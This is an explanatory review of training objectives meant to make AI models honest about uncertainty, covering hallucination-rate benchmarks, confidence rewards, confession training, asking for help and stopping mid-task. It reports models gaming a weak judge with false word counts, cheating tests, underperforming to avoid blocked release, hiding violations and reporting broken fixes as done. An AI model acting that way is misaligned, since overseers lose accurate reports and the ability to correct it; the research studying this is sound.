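### How often current models guess

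In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe a test that scores answers in much the same way. The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, and the prompt includes the instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

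They also report a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't get the right answer:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Right answers don't enter the calculation, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

The rate varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

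For three of these models, we can estimate the results on 100 questions from the published figures. The last two columns show what the same answers would score under stricter thresholds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at a 50% threshold | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |

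Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, but Carbon scores best at thresholds of 50% and 75%, and Argon scores best at 90%. The models might have answered more cautiously if the prompt had stated a stricter threshold, which is one reason to include the threshold in the prompt.

Leaderboards have begun to penalize guessing. In the latest version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. This incentive is small, and GPT-6.2 Astra still came second overall with a hallucination rate of 59%.

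These figures don't show which training objectives caused the differences. They also come from short questions that the models answered without tools, so a model that rarely guesses at facts may still report a fix as finished when it doesn't work.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstaining model has to draw the line between answering and not answering. If it states a probability instead, the user can draw the line, accepting 60% for a draft and demanding 95% for a change to live software. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

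*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities.

The model's average reward is always highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives a reward of 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating 90% would lower the average to 0.27, and stating 100% would lower it to 0.20.

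When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p*², so an answer that is more likely to be correct also always gets a higher average reward. A reward for accurate confidence alone, by contrast, would let the model get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other ways of grading confidence would still favor this over an honest guess in some cases, even with a bonus for right answers. With the logarithmic score, an honest 50% guess would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

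Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also trained on mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence.

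| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
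| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The HotpotQA scores after ordinary training are what a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the confidence reward made the model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error in that confidence only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even with the confidence reward, the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar tests was still large, averaging 21 percentage points.

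The AUROC matters more than the calibration error for catching failures. A model that gets 62% of questions right and states 62% confidence every time has no calibration error, but nobody could use its confidence to find the wrong answers. The new reward raised the AUROC to 0.69, a useful but modest signal. The ordinary model's token probabilities scored 0.72 on the same questions. Much of the information was therefore already in the model, and training mainly taught it to express it in words.

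Some of that signal probably comes from the questions. If a paragraph is missing, the model can lower its confidence without detecting any mistake in its own reasoning, much as a monitor can score well by recognising hard bugs. But confidence must also carry at least a little information about individual attempts, because when the model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its confidence gave more accurate results than a simple majority vote.

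Later researchers have kept the basic approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases the reward on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's possible answers are. Entropy may be a poor guide to mistakes a model makes every time, because answers that are always the same have no spread.

### A separate report that only rewards honesty

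OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead trains the model to produce a second output, the confession, in response to a system message sent after the main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty and completeness. That grade never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

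*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth should be easier for a model than learning to deceive the confession judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating gets more reward on average than honest work. Confessing honestly is easier, because the model only has to point to the line of code that tricks the tests, and the judge only has to check that line. If a lie fools the judge half of the time, honesty gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half of the time.

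OpenAI tested this by having a deliberately weak judge grade both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these violations in the letters, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

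This supports the argument, but the task suits it unusually well. In its written reasoning, the model had already noted that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It had a doubt on record before anyone asked for a confession. (OpenAI found that confessions also work when the model answers without written reasoning.)

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, so the model must have left a higher share of its violations unreported. If it misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations. Disclosure can also vary widely between repeats of the same training, so good results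 from one model don't show that the method works reliably.

The January 2026 follow-up used an improved version of the training and sorted confessions by how clearly they admitted bad behaviour. Training made little difference when nothing had gone wrong, because false confessions were already rare. When something had gone wrong, the trained model more often stated outright that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test that gave models a reason to underperform, because a score above 50% would prevent their release. In that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

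Barak and colleagues also gave monitors the confession, the written reasoning or both. In many cases, a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the written reasoning, although confessions helped on some tests. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not the kind of wrongdoing that confessions are meant to report.

### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

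OpenAI reports that when confessions fail, the model is usually confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring if the worry is deliberate deception, but it seriously limits the use of confessions for catching reasoning breakdowns. An agent can only confess to what it knows is wrong, so if it mistakenly believes that rounding caused the bug, it will honestly report a fix.

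Confession training gives the sincere agent little reason to doubt itself, because the judge has no answer key to check its report against. A sincere report that the invoices are now correct, with passing tests as evidence, would probably earn a high reward even if the invoices were wrong. But because the judge needs no answer key, developers can add confessions to any training task, including those where nobody knows whether the model complied.

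Confessions may still help with omissions. An agent that must go through each requirement may notice that it never tested credit notes or left half the files unopened. It has a record of those gaps even if it believes its work is correct.

Penalizing wrong answers and rewarding accurate confidence both require an answer key, so they can teach a model which kinds of task tend to confuse it. For example, the billing agent might correctly fix 60 of 100 bugs of a certain kind but be unable to tell which fixes were correct.

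- With a confidence reward, it should learn to state 60% every time. The company knows that it has to check all 100 fixes, but not which 40 are wrong.
- With a penalty and a 75% threshold, it should learn to decline all 100 bugs. This prevents 40 bad fixes and loses 60 good ones.
- With confession training, it may report success on all 100.

No objective can train the agent to pick out the 40 bad fixes unless something in those runs differs from the successful ones. Failed runs sometimes do contain such a difference. The agents that searched the web for answers had informative confidence by the end of a run, and probes could still find the truth inside models that had learned to bluff. In such cases, training could teach the model to report that information.

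### Asking for help partway

All three objectives produce their signal mainly at the end of a run, too late to prevent damage earlier in the run. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions are designed to come after the fact.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can ask for help while they work. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of essential information removed or made unclear. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing or unclear information.

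The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall (*R*) is the share of the gaps that it resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This formula penalizes both staying silent and asking too many questions. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a precision of 8% and scores only 14.5%.

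Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for missing information. On the software tasks, its success fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. These models are no longer the newest, but the large drops show that a model can be good at solving tasks without being good at asking for the information it needs.

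Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work, so a check before the run would have missed them. Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it had only the task description and 61% when it could also explore the database.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a version of Ask-F1 as the reward. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and software. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to signal trouble before a run ends.

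However, the problem in these tasks was missing information, and the researchers knew where it was missing because they had removed it. The same reward might teach the billing agent to ask whether refunds count as income. It would not obviously teach the agent to question its rounding theory, because the agent doesn't recognize a wrong belief as missing information. Trinh and colleagues saw this in some of their own agents, which held confident wrong beliefs and never detected that anything was missing.

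### Stopping partway

A reward for stopping is harder to design, because stopping is right only if the run would otherwise have failed or done harm. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents on a mix of possible and impossible tasks. An agent earns up to 1 point for completing a task and up to 0.3 for partial progress, but nothing extra for correctly giving up. It learns to stop from rules about when it has run out of options and from practice on the impossible tasks, so the paper does not claim that the reward itself taught agents to stop.

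*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and stop in the other, so an agent that always stops, or never does, gets one task in every pair wrong. In 37% of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only during the run, for example when a tool fails or two pieces of evidence conflict. A training reward built on such pairs would not teach agents to refuse everything.

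Developers can also train a separate monitor to stop the agent, without changing the agent itself, as Liang and colleagues did with StopLoss. Training on the final results of past runs raised one small monitor's average AUROC on ordinary software bugs from 0.49 to 0.61. That is still a weak signal, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on the monitor, so the agent isn't rewarded for learning to fool it.

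### Rewarding individual steps

Another way to bring the signal forward is to reward each step. *ViStep-RL* (2026) does this for agents that work with images. It divides a task into subgoals that a program can check, and gives each action the reward

*r* = change in progress − *e*/*n*

Progress runs from 0 to 1, *n* is the number of subgoals, and *e* is 1 if the action is an error (such as a broken rule, a failed check or an unsupported answer) and 0 otherwise. In a task with five equally important subgoals, completing one adds 0.2 and making an error subtracts 0.2. An agent that completes all five but makes two errors receives 0.6, whereas outcome-only training would give it the full reward.

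The reward counts only changes in progress, so an agent can't keep earning points for a subgoal it has already reached. If it undoes the subgoal, it loses those points.

Rewards like this could discourage an agent from making false claims midway through a run that later succeeds. They should apply to actions and claims that a program can check, because penalising a model for the content of its written reasoning may teach it to leave its mistakes and bad intentions out of that reasoning.

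Step rewards can penalize only the errors that their checks detect. They would not penalize the billing agent for its rounding theory unless the developer had included a checkpoint that tested it.
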